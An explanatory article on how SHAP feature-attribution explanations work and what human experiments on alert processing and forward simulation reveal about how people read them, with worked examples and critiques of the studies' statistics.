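# How people use SHAP explanations when judging a flagged prediction

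## The flagged case, the score and the SHAP explanation

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It compares the model's output for one case with the model's average output and divides the difference among the case's features. Each feature's contribution is a number that is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and it is now a standard way to explain models that use tables of data, such as banks' fraud-detection models.

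Many such models flag cases for a person to review. For example, a model flags a card payment as possible fraud, and an analyst decides whether the flag is right. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, call this work alert processing. A flagged case is a true positive if it really is positive (the payment was fraudulent) and a false positive if it is negative (the payment was honest). Reviewers who see only flagged cases can reject false positives, but they cannot catch fraud that the model missed. A simple baseline for their accuracy is to accept every flag without reading it. If 70% of a model's flags are right, a reviewer who does this will be right 70% of the time.

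Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, built a review screen that resembles professional risk tools. The screen shows the model's score for the case, between 0 and 1, and where that score ranks among all cases. A bar chart shows the four features with the largest contributions, and short, automatically generated sentences describe them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". The reviewer can also look up the raw value of each feature and compare it with the rest of the data. The reviewer then chooses "risk" or "no risk".

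A reviewer can treat the score as a probability only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match observed frequencies. About 70% of the cases that a well-calibrated model scores at 0.7 turn out to be positive. Weerts and colleagues warn that raw scores are often poorly calibrated, in which case the true share might be 50% or 90%. Even with perfect calibration, about three in ten cases flagged at 0.7 are flagged wrongly. Calibration describes groups of cases, so a reviewer can't tell from the score which flags are wrong.

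### An invented case

The case below is invented, but its features resemble those of the Adult dataset, census records that many experiments on explanations use. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and flags anyone with a score above 0.5. This person's score is 0.62, so the model predicts high income.

| Feature | Value | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
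| Base value | | | 0.24 |
| Age | 45 | +0.09 | 0.33 |
| Education | Bachelor's degree | +0.14 | 0.47 |
| Hours worked per week | 45 | +0.08 | 0.55 |
| Marital status | Married | +0.15 | 0.70 |
| Capital gain | $500 | −0.08 | 0.62 |

The base value, 0.24, is the model's average output over the background data, the cases whose values SHAP substitutes when it treats a feature as absent. If the model is well calibrated, about 62 of every 100 people with this person's score earn more than $50,000, so the flag is only somewhat more likely to be right than wrong.

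Four of the contributions probably match what a reader would expect, but the fifth may not. The capital gain lowered the score, even though it is money coming in and people with investments tend to be better off. A contribution like this, whose sign or size conflicts with what the reader believes about the feature, is a counter-intuitive contribution.

In the SHAP software, the usual chart for a single case is the *waterfall plot*, which has the same structure as the table. According to its documentation, the chart starts at the average output over the background data, and each bar moves the value up or down until it reaches the output for this case. For classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular library for tree-based models, SHAP by default reports contributions in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). On that scale, a score of 0.62 becomes about 0.49, and a bar of +0.5 does not mean fifty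 percentage points. The invented case uses probabilities throughout.

### How SHAP computes the contributions

The method comes from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find one employee's share, they compare the profit a group of colleagues makes with and without that employee. The difference depends on who is in the group, since a second salesperson adds less if the first has already reached every customer, so the Shapley value is a weighted average of the differences over all possible groups of colleagues.

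In SHAP the features take the place of employees and the model's output takes the place of profit. A model cannot usually run with a feature missing, so something has to fill the gap. In the most common version, features that count as present keep the values of the case under review, absent features take values from the background data, and the software averages the model's output over many such fillings. Write $v(S)$ for that average when the features in the set $S$ are present. With $d$ features in all, forming the set $F$, the contribution of feature $i$ is

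$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in average output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction in front weights that change by the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The formula is therefore equivalent to adding the features one at a time in some order, recording how much the average output changes when feature $i$ is added, and averaging that change over every order.

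Suppose a smaller version of the income model uses only age and education. Its average output is 0.24. With only the person's age present the average is 0.30, with only education present it is 0.35, and with both it is 0.47. Age adds 0.06 if it comes first (0.30 − 0.24) and 0.12 if it comes after education (0.47 − 0.35), so its contribution is the mean, 0.09. Education adds 0.11 if it comes first and 0.17 if it comes second, so its contribution is 0.14. Each feature adds 0.06 more when the other is already present, so neither has a single true effect in this model. The Shapley value splits that extra 0.06 evenly between them.

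The example also shows why contributions add up. Whatever the order, the steps begin at the base value and end at the score, so in every order they sum to the gap between the two, and averaging over orders does not change that sum. In symbols, with $\phi_0$ for the base value and $f(x)$ for the score,

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i$$

or, for the invented case, 0.24 + 0.09 + 0.14 + 0.08 + 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.62. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that only one way of dividing up the score has this property along with two others. One is that a missing feature gets a contribution of zero. The other is that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's contribution must not fall.

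The running totals in the table are only a reading aid. After the first row the total is 0.33, but the smaller model's average output with only age present was 0.30. Each running total is a sum of averages, so it need not equal the model's output for a person when only some features are known.

The computation needed for an exact calculation grows quickly with the number of features. Five features give 32 possible sets, but the 54 features in the card-payment data that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used would give about 18 quadrillion. The software therefore takes samples, or uses shortcuts that rely on the structure of a particular kind of model, such as a decision tree.

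### What a contribution means

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe the contributions as an answer to the contrastive question of why the model gave this output and not the average one. For the invented case, the question is why the score is 0.62 and not 0.24, and the +0.14 for education is one part of the answer. They add that the average can be an odd comparison, since there may be no real person the model would score at 0.24. The answer also depends on the background data. If the analyst had included only university graduates, the base value would probably be higher and the degree would explain less. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue for this reason that studies should always report the reference and the treatment of absent features (which can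 change the contributions a good deal) along with the results.

A contribution of −0.08 from capital gain does not mean that the score would have been 0.70 without the capital gain, though this is a common reading. The −0.08 is a weighted average over the 16 possible sets of the other four features, with background values replacing any that are absent. Changing $500 to $0 and leaving the other features alone is a different calculation, which anyone with access to the model can run. Kumar and colleagues give a small example of how much the two can differ. A model has a single feature $x$ and the output $2-(x-1)^2$. Across the population, $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average output is 0. Someone with $x=1$ gets an output of 2, so the contribution of $x$ is +2. That output is the model's maximum, so any change in $x$ would lower it, even though the +2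 might suggest to that person that a higher $x$ would raise it.

A contribution is not a causal effect in the world either, so the +0.15 for marital status does not mean that marriage raises a person's income. As Chen and colleagues point out, SHAP changes the numbers going into the model, not the real things behind them. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP library's own documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues accept SHAP as a way to explain what a model is doing, but caution against using it to decide what to change in order to alter outcomes.

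*cc-Shapley* (2026) gives a medical example in which the causal reading is wrong. A model estimates the probability of diabetes from a patient's blood glucose and recent carbohydrate intake, and high carbohydrate intake gets a negative contribution. Read causally, this would mean that eating carbohydrates protects against diabetes, which is false. The contribution is more likely negative because a recent meal accounts for part of a high glucose reading, which makes the reading weaker evidence of disease. The negative sign is reasonable, but a reader needs to know how meals affect blood glucose to see why.

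For someone processing alerts, the most important limit of SHAP is that it can't show whether a flag is correct. It calculates contributions from the model, the case's feature values and the background data, without using the true outcome. Suppose two people both match the invented case on all five features, but one earns $80,000 and the other $42,000. They get the same score and the same contributions, though the flag is right for the first and wrong for the second. The contributions add up to 0.62 in both cases, so a correct sum doesn't show that the prediction is correct. SHAP's documentation describes a contribution as the impact of the "evidence" that a feature provides, which is fair as long as the reader remembers that the impact is on the model's output. To judge the flag, the reviewer needs other information, such as knowledge of how incomes work or a fact about the person that the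 model never had.

### Judging a prediction and simulating the model

Experiments on explanations give people different tasks, and the difference matters a great deal when interpreting the results. In forward simulation, participants see a case and an explanation and have to predict the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, specify that participants are scored without regard to the true outcome. In the notation of *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), the model predicts $\hat{y}$, the participant estimates $\check{y}$, and the participant does well when $\check{y}$ is close to $\hat{y}$. In alert processing, by contrast, the reviewer already knows $\hat{y}$ and has to decide whether it matches the true outcome $y$.

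A participant in a forward simulation who answers "high income" for the person on $42,000 is correct, because the model predicts that, but a reviewer who gives the same answer in alert processing has let a false positive through. The two tasks also require different skills. Someone who knows the base value and sees all the contributions can solve the forward simulation by adding them together, without knowing what a capital gain is, but that sum can't show whether the flag is right.

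Bin Rawshan and colleagues defend forward simulation by arguing that people need to understand a model's predictions before they can work well with it. That seems reasonable, but understanding may not be enough. Weerts and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in which explanations of this kind made people significantly better at forward simulation. They caution that it does not directly follow that SHAP is useful for alert processing.

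### Simplified tasks and real ones

Studies also differ in who takes part and how realistic the work is. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three types, and their terms have become standard:

- **Application-grounded** evaluation puts domain experts to work on their real task, or on a part of it. Doctors diagnosing patients with a particular disease would be an example.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation uses real people, often without special expertise, on a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Forward simulation usually belongs here, as do tests in which people pick the better of two explanations.
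- **Functionally-grounded** evaluation involves no people. Researchers calculate some property of the explanation, for instance how quickly the model becomes uncertain as they remove the features with the largest contributions.

Simplified tasks are cheaper, easier to control and allow more people to be recruited, but they have drawbacks that depend on the design. Bin Rawshan and colleagues limited each dataset to five features and chose subjects such as wine quality and forest cover, partly so that participants' prior knowledge would not affect the results. This is sensible for studying how people read a chart, but it removes the knowledge that a reviewer processing alerts needs to question a flag. Weerts and colleagues wanted participants who knew enough about the subject to judge whether an explanation was reasonable, so their first experiment used income prediction, a subject on which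 most adults have some opinion. However, their participants were mostly students, and none of them had to answer for a wrong decision.

The study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues falls between a simplified test and an application-grounded one. It includes 3,735 case reviews on four public datasets and one private set of card payments, and some took place in a test system connected to a real fraud-review process. But only 5 of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. Many of the others knew a lot about machine learning, which is different from knowing what fraud looks like, so the pooled results are weaker evidence about working analysts than the setting might suggest.

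## What people cited as evidence in the alert-processing experiments

In the two experiments by Weerts and colleagues, 159 people processed alerts, each with SHAP explanations for some alerts but not others. The researchers counted correct answers and collected written reasons. In these reasons, they identified three uses of SHAP: as support for the prediction, as grounds for adjusting the score and, rarely, as a reason for people to change their minds.

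The researchers thought SHAP could improve accuracy in two ways. Reviewers might question a flag if a large contribution seemed counter-intuitive, or they might consider a feature they had overlooked after seeing its large contribution. The researchers also expected reasonable-looking explanations to save time and mental effort, but only for cases with many features. Working memory is limited, so a chart that picks out a few features could help with a long list, but with a short list it mostly adds more to read.

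### Experiment 1: the same cases without and then with SHAP

The participants were 102 students on an undergraduate introductory course in machine learning. They judged high-income flags on cases from the Adult dataset, using five features. The flags came from a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. Everyone saw the feature values, the score and the base value, and the SHAP version also showed the feature contributions. The experiment therefore measures what SHAP adds to a score, which is a harder test for SHAP than comparing an explained flag with a flag shown alone.

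Weerts and colleagues measured accuracy on ten cases. Participants answered each case without SHAP, then answered it again with SHAP. This compares the same person on the same case, so differences in skill or difficulty cannot distort the result. The researchers attribute any change in accuracy to the added information, which is a little too strong. The SHAP version always came second, so some participants may have corrected themselves because they looked twice, and others may have been reluctant to abandon an answer they had just given.

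Participants were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% of the time with it. The researchers compared the two using McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that changed from wrong to right with the number that changed from right to wrong. The p-value was 0.346, so a difference this large would be unsurprising if SHAP had no effect. Their threshold for significance was 0.005, the usual 0.05 divided by ten, because a study with many tests is otherwise likely to produce at least one false positive.

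A non-significant result does not show that SHAP made no difference, since a small study can easily miss a real effect. As Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, no test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but researchers can rule out effects large enough to matter. They choose the smallest difference they would care about and then run two one-sided tests, one against a gain of at least that size and one against a loss of at least that size. If the data reject both, the true difference probably lies between the two bounds. Weerts and colleagues set the bounds at five percentage points. With $d$ for the observed difference in accuracy and $SE$ for its standard error, the two test statistics are

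$$z_L=\frac{d+0.05}{SE},\qquad z_U=\frac{d-0.05}{SE}$$

The value of $z_L$ was 5.27, which is evidence against a loss of five points or more, and the value of $z_U$ was −3.20, which is evidence against a gain of five points or more. Both are farther from zero than the cut-off of about 2.58 for a threshold of 0.005, so the experiment provides evidence that any effect on accuracy was smaller than five points.

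The researchers did not report how many answers participants changed after seeing SHAP, but the two values allow a rough estimate. Solving the equations gives a gain of about 1.2 percentage points, which is smaller than the rounded percentages suggest. With the standard formula for paired answers, the same figures imply that participants changed roughly 135 of their 978 answers, a little over 70 from wrong to right and a little over 60 from right to wrong. If this is about right, SHAP (or the second look) changed about one answer in seven, almost as often for the worse as for the better.

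There are reasons for caution about the equivalence result. The calculation treats the 978 pairs of answers as independent, although each participant supplied up to ten of them and they all concern the same ten cases. The true uncertainty is probably larger, especially about how people would do on other cases. Weerts and colleagues also describe the equivalence test as post hoc, whereas Lakens recommends setting the bounds in advance. Bounds of five percentage points may also be too wide for some purposes. A bank that reviews 100,000 alerts a year would presumably care about a change of three points, which is 3,000 decisions.

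The participants' 61% accuracy is also hard to judge because the researchers do not report how many of the ten flags were right. If seven were right, accepting every flag would have given 70% accuracy.

### Mental effort in Experiment 1

Before the accuracy round, Weerts and colleagues gave participants five cases without SHAP, then five different cases with it, and asked them to rate their mental effort on a nine-point scale. Average effort was 4.74 without SHAP and 4.81 with it (p = 0.51). An equivalence test with bounds of half a point also passed, so the researchers concluded there was no meaningful difference.

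This comparison is weaker than the one for accuracy. The two sets contained different cases, and the SHAP set always came second, when participants had more practice but may also have been more tired. The researchers also left two of the five SHAP cases out of the comparison because participants had rated them as significantly easier than the rest. That is reasonable if the cases were easy in themselves, but if the explanations made them easy, leaving them out removed the benefit the experiment was designed to detect. No participant rated those cases without SHAP, so there is no way to tell which is true. In any case, the researchers' own reasoning about working memory gives little cause to expect a saving with only five features.

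### Four kinds of evidence

After the tasks, participants discussed the results in small groups and wrote 22 reports. Each group had to consider whether and how it could have told the true positives from the false positives among the ten cases in the accuracy round. The researchers coded the reports for every piece of evidence that a group used to decide about a case. They used grounded theory, which draws the categories from the texts, not from a preset list. They found ten types of evidence and sorted them into four categories. The examples in this table apply the categories to the invented case from the previous section.

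| Kind of evidence | How often groups cited it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values | Most often | "A married 45-year-old with a degree probably earns that much." |
| Score | Second most often | "The model gives only 0.62, so it could well be wrong." |
| SHAP values | No frequency given | "The degree raised the score, which makes sense." |
| Similar cases | Sometimes | "The last person like this turned out to earn less." |

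Groups relied most on the feature values, which makes sense because people can apply their own knowledge of jobs and pay to them. The score came second, which worried Weerts and colleagues more because a poorly calibrated score can mislead even a careful reader. Participants also mentioned similar cases, which they must have remembered from earlier in the session because the task screen did not show any. The same team also built a display of similar past cases for fraud analysts, presented in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019).

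### Three uses of SHAP

When the contributions matched a group's expectations, the group took this as evidence that the prediction was correct. In the invented case, a reader might see that education and working hours both raised the score, think this makes sense and become more confident that the flag is right.

When a contribution was counter-intuitive, groups typically "adjusted" the score. Weerts and colleagues quote a single example, in which a group said that a fairly low score was "mainly brought down by having a positive capital gain which is quite counter-intuitive". The group evidently thought that the model was wrong to treat a capital gain as evidence against a high income, and that the true probability was therefore higher than the score.

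When planning the study, the researchers had imagined a reviewer doubting the flag because a contribution raised the score for a bad reason. In this example, the suspect contribution lowered the score, so rejecting it made the flag look more credible. The effect of rejecting a contribution depends on its sign, so a reader who distrusts part of the model's reasoning can end up trusting its prediction more. In the invented case, a reader who ignored the −0.08 for capital gain would adjust the score from 0.62 to 0.70.

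In rare cases, participants changed their initial beliefs because of the SHAP explanation. The researchers give no example, so it is unclear whether these participants changed their view of a particular person or of how a feature such as capital gain relates to income. The difference matters because someone who learned something general from an explanation might apply it to later cases.

Weerts and colleagues write that participants "typically" adjusted the score and "in rare cases" changed their beliefs, but they do not say how many of the 22 reports contained each use. Rare changes of belief could be consistent with the reconstruction above, in which participants changed about one answer in seven. Someone undecided at 0.55 might change their answer after a small adjustment to the score, and would probably not describe this as a change of belief.

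The groups wrote their reports after the tasks, and Weerts and colleagues stress that the reports do not necessarily reflect what participants did while they were deciding. Participants were asked to consider how they could have separated the true positives from the false positives, which suggests that they knew the answers by then, and it is easy to find good reasons for an answer one already knows. A group report can also hide disagreement, or record mainly the opinion of its most confident member. The reports are good evidence that people find all three uses natural, but much weaker evidence of how often people decide a case based on each one.

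### Experiment 2: different people see different versions

The researchers changed the design for their second experiment so that participants saw all the information about a case at once, as they would in a real decision-support system. The model, again a random forest, now used thirteen features, including age, absences and previous failures, to predict whether pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools would pass mathematics. The 57 participants, who took part in two separate runs, were mainly graduate and PhD students in computer science or data science with a basic knowledge of SHAP.

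The experiment used a crossover design. The researchers divided the cases into sets A and B and randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group saw set A with SHAP and set B without, and the other saw the reverse, with the two kinds of case alternating throughout. Nobody saw a case twice, which removes the problem of the second look in Experiment 1. But the comparison for each case is between different people, so it takes more data to detect a given effect.

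The researchers expected the benefits to depend on whether an explanation seemed reasonable, so they first measured how reasonable the explanations seemed in a pretest with 20 other students. For each of 20 pupils, ten of these students judged whether each feature value made the positive class more likely, less likely or neither. The researchers then calculated how well these judgements matched the SHAP values, using a rank correlation that gives more weight to the largest positive and negative contributions.

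Agreement was above 0.20 for most cases. Weerts and colleagues call this strong, though it would count as weak for an ordinary correlation. Agreement was seldom much below zero, so the experiment included few, if any, cases in which SHAP clearly contradicted what people believed. The experiment was therefore not well suited to showing how counter-intuitive explanations affect accuracy. The pretest also measured the average intuition of other students, so an individual participant could have found an explanation odd even when agreement was high.

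### Accuracy, speed and effort in Experiment 2

The researchers fitted a logistic model to predict whether an answer was correct. The predictors were whether the participant saw SHAP, how well SHAP matched intuition for that case, and the interaction between the two, which tested whether SHAP helped more when it matched intuition better. None of the three effects was significant.

| Effect on the log-odds of a correct answer | Estimate | 95% interval | p-value |
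|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP shown | 0.12 | −0.71 to 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Agreement with intuition | −7.17 | −13.47 to −0.87 | 0.026 |
| Interaction of the two | 0.70 | −1.98 to 3.38 | 0.61 |

The result for SHAP is much less informative than the one from Experiment 1. For a participant who would be right 60% of the time without SHAP on a case with an agreement value of zero, the interval for accuracy with SHAP runs from about 42% to 80%. These data are compatible with both a large benefit and a large harm, and the researchers did not report an equivalence test for this experiment.

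The agreement coefficient is the only one whose 95% interval excludes zero, but it is weak evidence of an effect. Its p-value of 0.026 is well above the researchers' threshold of 0.005, and ten independent tests with no real effects would produce at least one p-value this low about 23% of the time. The estimate implies that participants did worse on cases where SHAP matched intuition, with a rise of 0.1 in agreement roughly halving the odds of a correct answer. If the effect is real, one possible reason is that people who see a plausible explanation relax and accept a wrong flag.

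A more basic problem with the story is that, in a model with an interaction and the usual coding (0 without SHAP, 1 with SHAP), the agreement coefficient describes participants who did *not* see the explanation, so it could not have lulled them. Any harm from seeing a plausible explanation would appear in the interaction, which is small and positive. A simpler possibility is that some cases were hard for both people and the model. If a pupil's record pointed one way but the result went the other, the model's flag would be wrong, the explanation would seem intuitive, and many participants would answer wrongly with or without SHAP. With so few cases, two or three like this could account for much of the coefficient.

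The experiment does not settle whether SHAP saved time. Even after the researchers transformed the timing data, it did not meet the statistical model's assumptions, and they say they can draw no conclusions from it. Their later summary lists speed among the measures without a significant difference, which makes the result sound firmer than it is.

Mental effort was 0.27 points higher with SHAP, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.167). As the researchers had predicted, SHAP may have reduced effort when it agreed with intuition, but this interaction was not significant either (−0.94, p = 0.129). The interaction's printed interval, −1.16 to 0.272, is not centred on the estimate, so the lower limit is probably a misprint for −2.16.

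### Features that people mentioned more often with SHAP

In Experiment 2, individual participants explained each decision immediately after making it, so they had much less time to rationalise than the groups in Experiment 1. The researchers counted words in these replies rather than sorting the replies into the three uses. For each case, they compared the share of replies containing each term when participants had SHAP and when they did not. Where the shares differed by more than 20 percentage points, they read the replies.

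That left 20 terms to check. Some gaps came only from wording, as when one group wrote "study time" and the other "studytime". In others, participants mentioned a feature to disagree with the explanation. One participant wrote that they did not give much weight to a pupil having no previous failures. This is a small piece of evidence that people discount contributions while deciding, not only when they look back.

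In five of the fourteen cases, the explanation did seem to have affected participants' reasoning:

| Case | Feature | Contribution | Mentioned without SHAP | Mentioned with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | Number of absences | +0.08 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 11 of 29 (38%) |
| A4 | Previous failures | +0.05 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| A7 | Higher education | −0.08 | 1 of 17 (6%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |
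| B3 | Number of absences | +0.04 | 3 of 30 (10%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| B6 | Paid maths classes | −0.01 | 1 of 28 (4%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

The largest contributions in this dataset were typically between 0.07 and 0.11 in absolute size, so those in A2 and A7 were among the largest and those in A4 and B3 were moderate. Weerts and colleagues conclude that large SHAP values can draw attention to features that people would otherwise ignore. "Ignore" is slightly too strong, since in every row at least one person without SHAP mentioned the feature, but the pattern fits the second of the two ways they had hoped SHAP would improve accuracy.

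Case B6 does not fit this pattern. The share of replies that mentioned paid maths classes rose from 4% to 25%, although the feature's contribution was only −0.01. Participants may have thought of the feature just because the chart listed it. The rise could also be chance, since it is based on four replies. An exact test on this row alone gives a p-value of about 0.05, and the researchers found the row by looking through many combinations of terms and cases. The gap for absences in A2, the widest in the table, also gives a p-value of about 0.05.

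Each row is therefore weak evidence on its own, but the overall direction is more convincing. The screening would also have caught terms that became less common with SHAP, but the researchers found no feature that only people without SHAP considered. The explanations seem to have added features to participants' reasoning without displacing others.

The word counts do not show how participants used the features they noticed. A participant might mention absences as a reason to accept or reject the flag, or only to say that they do not matter much. The researchers do not say whether "positive" meant passing or failing in this experiment, so it is unclear whether the +0.08 for absences in A2 made a pass or a failure more likely. Noticing a feature helps only if the reader interprets it correctly. A pupil's absences, for example, may be due to illness or lack of interest, and the data do not show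 which.

### Students, short feature lists and the three uses

The participants had some advantages over most people who process alerts. They were studying machine learning or related subjects, and those in Experiment 2 already knew the basics of SHAP, so confusion about what the chart was probably doesn't explain the lack of a clear benefit. They also had everyday knowledge of school and work, but they lacked experience of making the decision itself. A fraud analyst who has seen hundreds of stolen cards may be better at recognising when a contribution is odd for a good reason. However, a later trial by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues included some professional analysts and also found no improvement in performance.

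A more specific limitation is the small number of features. Weerts and colleagues expected explanations to save time and effort only when there were many features, and they wanted to repeat the experiments with more. Five features are easy to read without help, and even thirteen fit on one screen. Fraud models often use dozens, so there is more need for a chart that picks out the important ones.

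Short lists probably also affected how people used SHAP. The description of the three uses comes from Experiment 1, where a group could check whether each of the five contributions made sense. A reviewer who sees only the four largest of 54 contributions cannot do this. If the group that objected to capital gain had seen only the top four contributions, and capital gain had ranked fifth, it would have had no reason to adjust the score.

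## How people turn a chart of contributions into a judgement

The written reasons in the alert-processing experiments show what evidence people cited, but not how they got from the chart to an answer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues studied this by asking 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting a model's output, a task called forward simulation. In the examples they quote, each case is a wine with five features, such as alcohol and sulphates, and the participant has to say whether the model labels it Type 1 or Type 2. Participants answered first from the feature values alone and again with a chart, and then saw the model's prediction.

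The researchers compared charts of signed contributions, which used a different colour for each label, with charts of importance scores. Importance scores keep the contributions that support the model's prediction, set the rest to zero and give no direction. For the invented income case, an importance chart would have bars for marital status, education, age and working hours but not for capital gain, the one contribution that a reader might find counter-intuitive.

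### Adding up signed bars

Everyone who saw signed contributions estimated by eye which label had more total influence behind it, since the bars had no numbers, and chose that label. Participants often looked only at the largest bars and turned to the smaller ones when the two sides seemed close. One chose Type 1 "because Alcohol has a very large red bar". Another went by which colour there was more of.

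Bin Rawshan and colleagues treat all of these as one strategy, attribution sum. The shortcuts usually give the same answer as the full sum, but they can give a different one. The table shows four invented people. Each person's sum starts from the base value of 0.24, and the model predicts high income if the total is above 0.5.

| Contributions | Score | Model's prediction | Answer from the largest bar | Answer from counting bars |
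|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.15, +0.14, +0.09, +0.08, −0.08 | 0.62 | High | High | High |
| +0.40, −0.02, −0.02, −0.02, −0.02 | 0.56 | High | High | Low |
| −0.12, +0.10, +0.10, +0.10, +0.10 | 0.52 | High | Low | High |
| +0.04, +0.04, +0.04, +0.04, +0.04 | 0.44 | Low | High | High |

In the last row, every bar points up, but the model predicts low income because the bars raise the score by only 0.20. To compare the score with the threshold, a reader also has to remember the base value.

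### Reading importance scores without directions

With importance scores, participants had to supply the directions themselves or do without them, and their reasoning varied much more.

Some participants recalled which type each feature pointed to and then added up the scores. One thought high sulphates pointed to Type 2, but chose Type 1 because the other features together seemed to outweigh them. By the researchers' definition, every visible bar supported the predicted label, so no bar offset another. The tutorial described the bars only as levels of importance, so participants had little reason to suspect this.

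Others used the scores to decide which features to compare with earlier cases. One participant saw that alcohol and sulphates were the most important features, remembered a wine with similar values for both, and chose Type 2. A reader doing the same in the income example would recall other married people with degrees and pay little attention to age or working hours.

A few participants read the scores as if they were feature values. One had a rule that a wine was Type 1 if vinegar taint was more important than alcohol, whatever the wine's actual alcohol content. This is unreliable because a feature can be important for opposite reasons. A strong wine and a weak wine might both have a long alcohol bar, even though alcohol supports a different label in each.

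Finally, some participants ignored the chart and judged by a few favoured features, as people without a chart did. One used the importance scores a lot at first, but stopped trusting them because the answers they led to were sometimes wrong.

### How CoAX models these strategies

CoAX is a set of small mathematical models, one for each strategy, that try to reproduce a person's answers. Most of them assume that people compare the case in front of them with cases they remember. The weight of a remembered case $x'$ when someone judges a new case $x$ is

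$$S(x,x')=e^{-\alpha d(x,x')+A},\qquad A=-\lambda\ln(\Delta t)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two cases' feature values, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. $A$ represents fading memory, with $\Delta t$ for the time since the person saw the case. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so a case seen four time units ago has half the weight of an equally similar case seen one unit ago. Below a certain level of $A$ the person has forgotten the case altogether. The probability of choosing a label is that label's share of the total weight:

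$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{x':\,y'=y}S(x,x')}{\sum_{x'}S(x,x')}$$

Suppose a reader remembers two people. The model labelled the first high income and the second low income. The first is at distance 0.08 and was seen one time unit ago. The second is closer, at 0.04, but was seen four units ago. With $\alpha$ at 25, their weights are about 0.14 and 0.18, so the reader chooses high income 42% of the time. If memory did not fade, the reader would choose it 27% of the time.

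The strategies differ in what CoAX uses to measure the distance between cases. For a reader with favoured features, it uses the few features whose values best separate the two labels among the remembered cases, regardless of what the chart shows. For a reader who matches cases on the important features, it uses the features with the highest importance scores in each case. For a reader who treats importance as a feature value, it compares the importance scores themselves.

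Attribution sum works differently. Each feature $r$ has a score $a_r$ and a direction $y_r$, which is +1 for one label and −1 for the other, and

$$P(y=1)=\sigma\Bigl(\zeta\sum_r a_r y_r\Bigr)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability, with a total of zero giving 50%, and $\zeta$ determines how strongly a given total sways the person. Signed bars show the direction of each feature's contribution, but importance scores don't, so CoAX has to estimate it from remembered cases with similar values of that feature, which can add error.

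### Which strategies were common and which were accurate

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then ran an online study with 335 participants. Each participant saw signed contributions, importance scores or no chart, and worked on one of three datasets. Only the forest-cover charts used SHAP. The other two used LIME, an alternative method that fits a simple linear model around the case and also produces signed contributions. These are the shares of answers that matched the model's prediction:

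| Dataset | No chart | Importance scores | Signed contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (LIME) | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| Wine Quality (LIME) | 61% | 65% | 84% |
| Forest Cover (SHAP) | 58% | 62% | 95% |

Participants did significantly better with signed contributions than with importance scores on the wine and forest data, but not on the income data. Most of the benefit depended on seeing the chart. On the forest data, participants who had trained with signed SHAP contributions matched the model only 57% of the time when the researchers removed the chart, about the same as people who had never seen one. They had learned to get the answer from the chart but apparently had not learned how the model judged forests.

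To infer strategies, the researchers fitted CoAX to the answers and chose the strategy that explained each session best. Attribution sum was the only strategy they found among people looking at signed bars. With importance scores on the screen, the shares varied by dataset:

| Strategy with importance scores | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Recalling directions and adding up | 37–39% |
| Favoured features, ignoring the chart | 22–35% |
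| Matching remembered cases on the important features | 18–37% |
| Treating importance as a feature value | 3–7% |

Random guessing best described the answers of about 14% of participants, and the researchers excluded them when comparing strategies. Among people using importance scores, those who added up the scores were the most accurate, and significantly more accurate than those who relied on favoured features. People who matched the case to ones they remembered generally came second, but on two of the three datasets they were not significantly less accurate than those who added up the scores.

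These results don't show that teaching people to add up the bars would make them more accurate. The researchers didn't assign strategies, so the more careful participants may have chosen the better ones. They also inferred each participant's strategy from the same answers they marked as right or wrong, so someone who happened to get most answers right would tend to look like someone who added up the bars.

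CoAX fits participants' answers for signed charts well, giving them an average probability of about 73% (a geometric mean), where guessing would give 50%. But a small neural network did better on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. It scored 21.3 and CoAX scored 25.7, where lower is better. The fit is therefore not decisive, and the think-aloud comments are at least as important in showing that people reason this way.

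The participants were also a selected group. The researchers excluded another 165 people, a third of those who took the screening test, because they failed basic questions about the display, such as which two features contributed towards Type 2. Untrained readers of such charts would presumably include many people like those excluded.

### Why the signs made people's reasoning more alike

The researchers think signed bars led to a single strategy because the two colours show the prediction as a contest between labels, which makes it obvious to weigh the two sides. An importance score gives only the size of an influence, so readers have to find its direction elsewhere. Some participants tried to remember it, some looked for similar cases, and some stopped using the chart.

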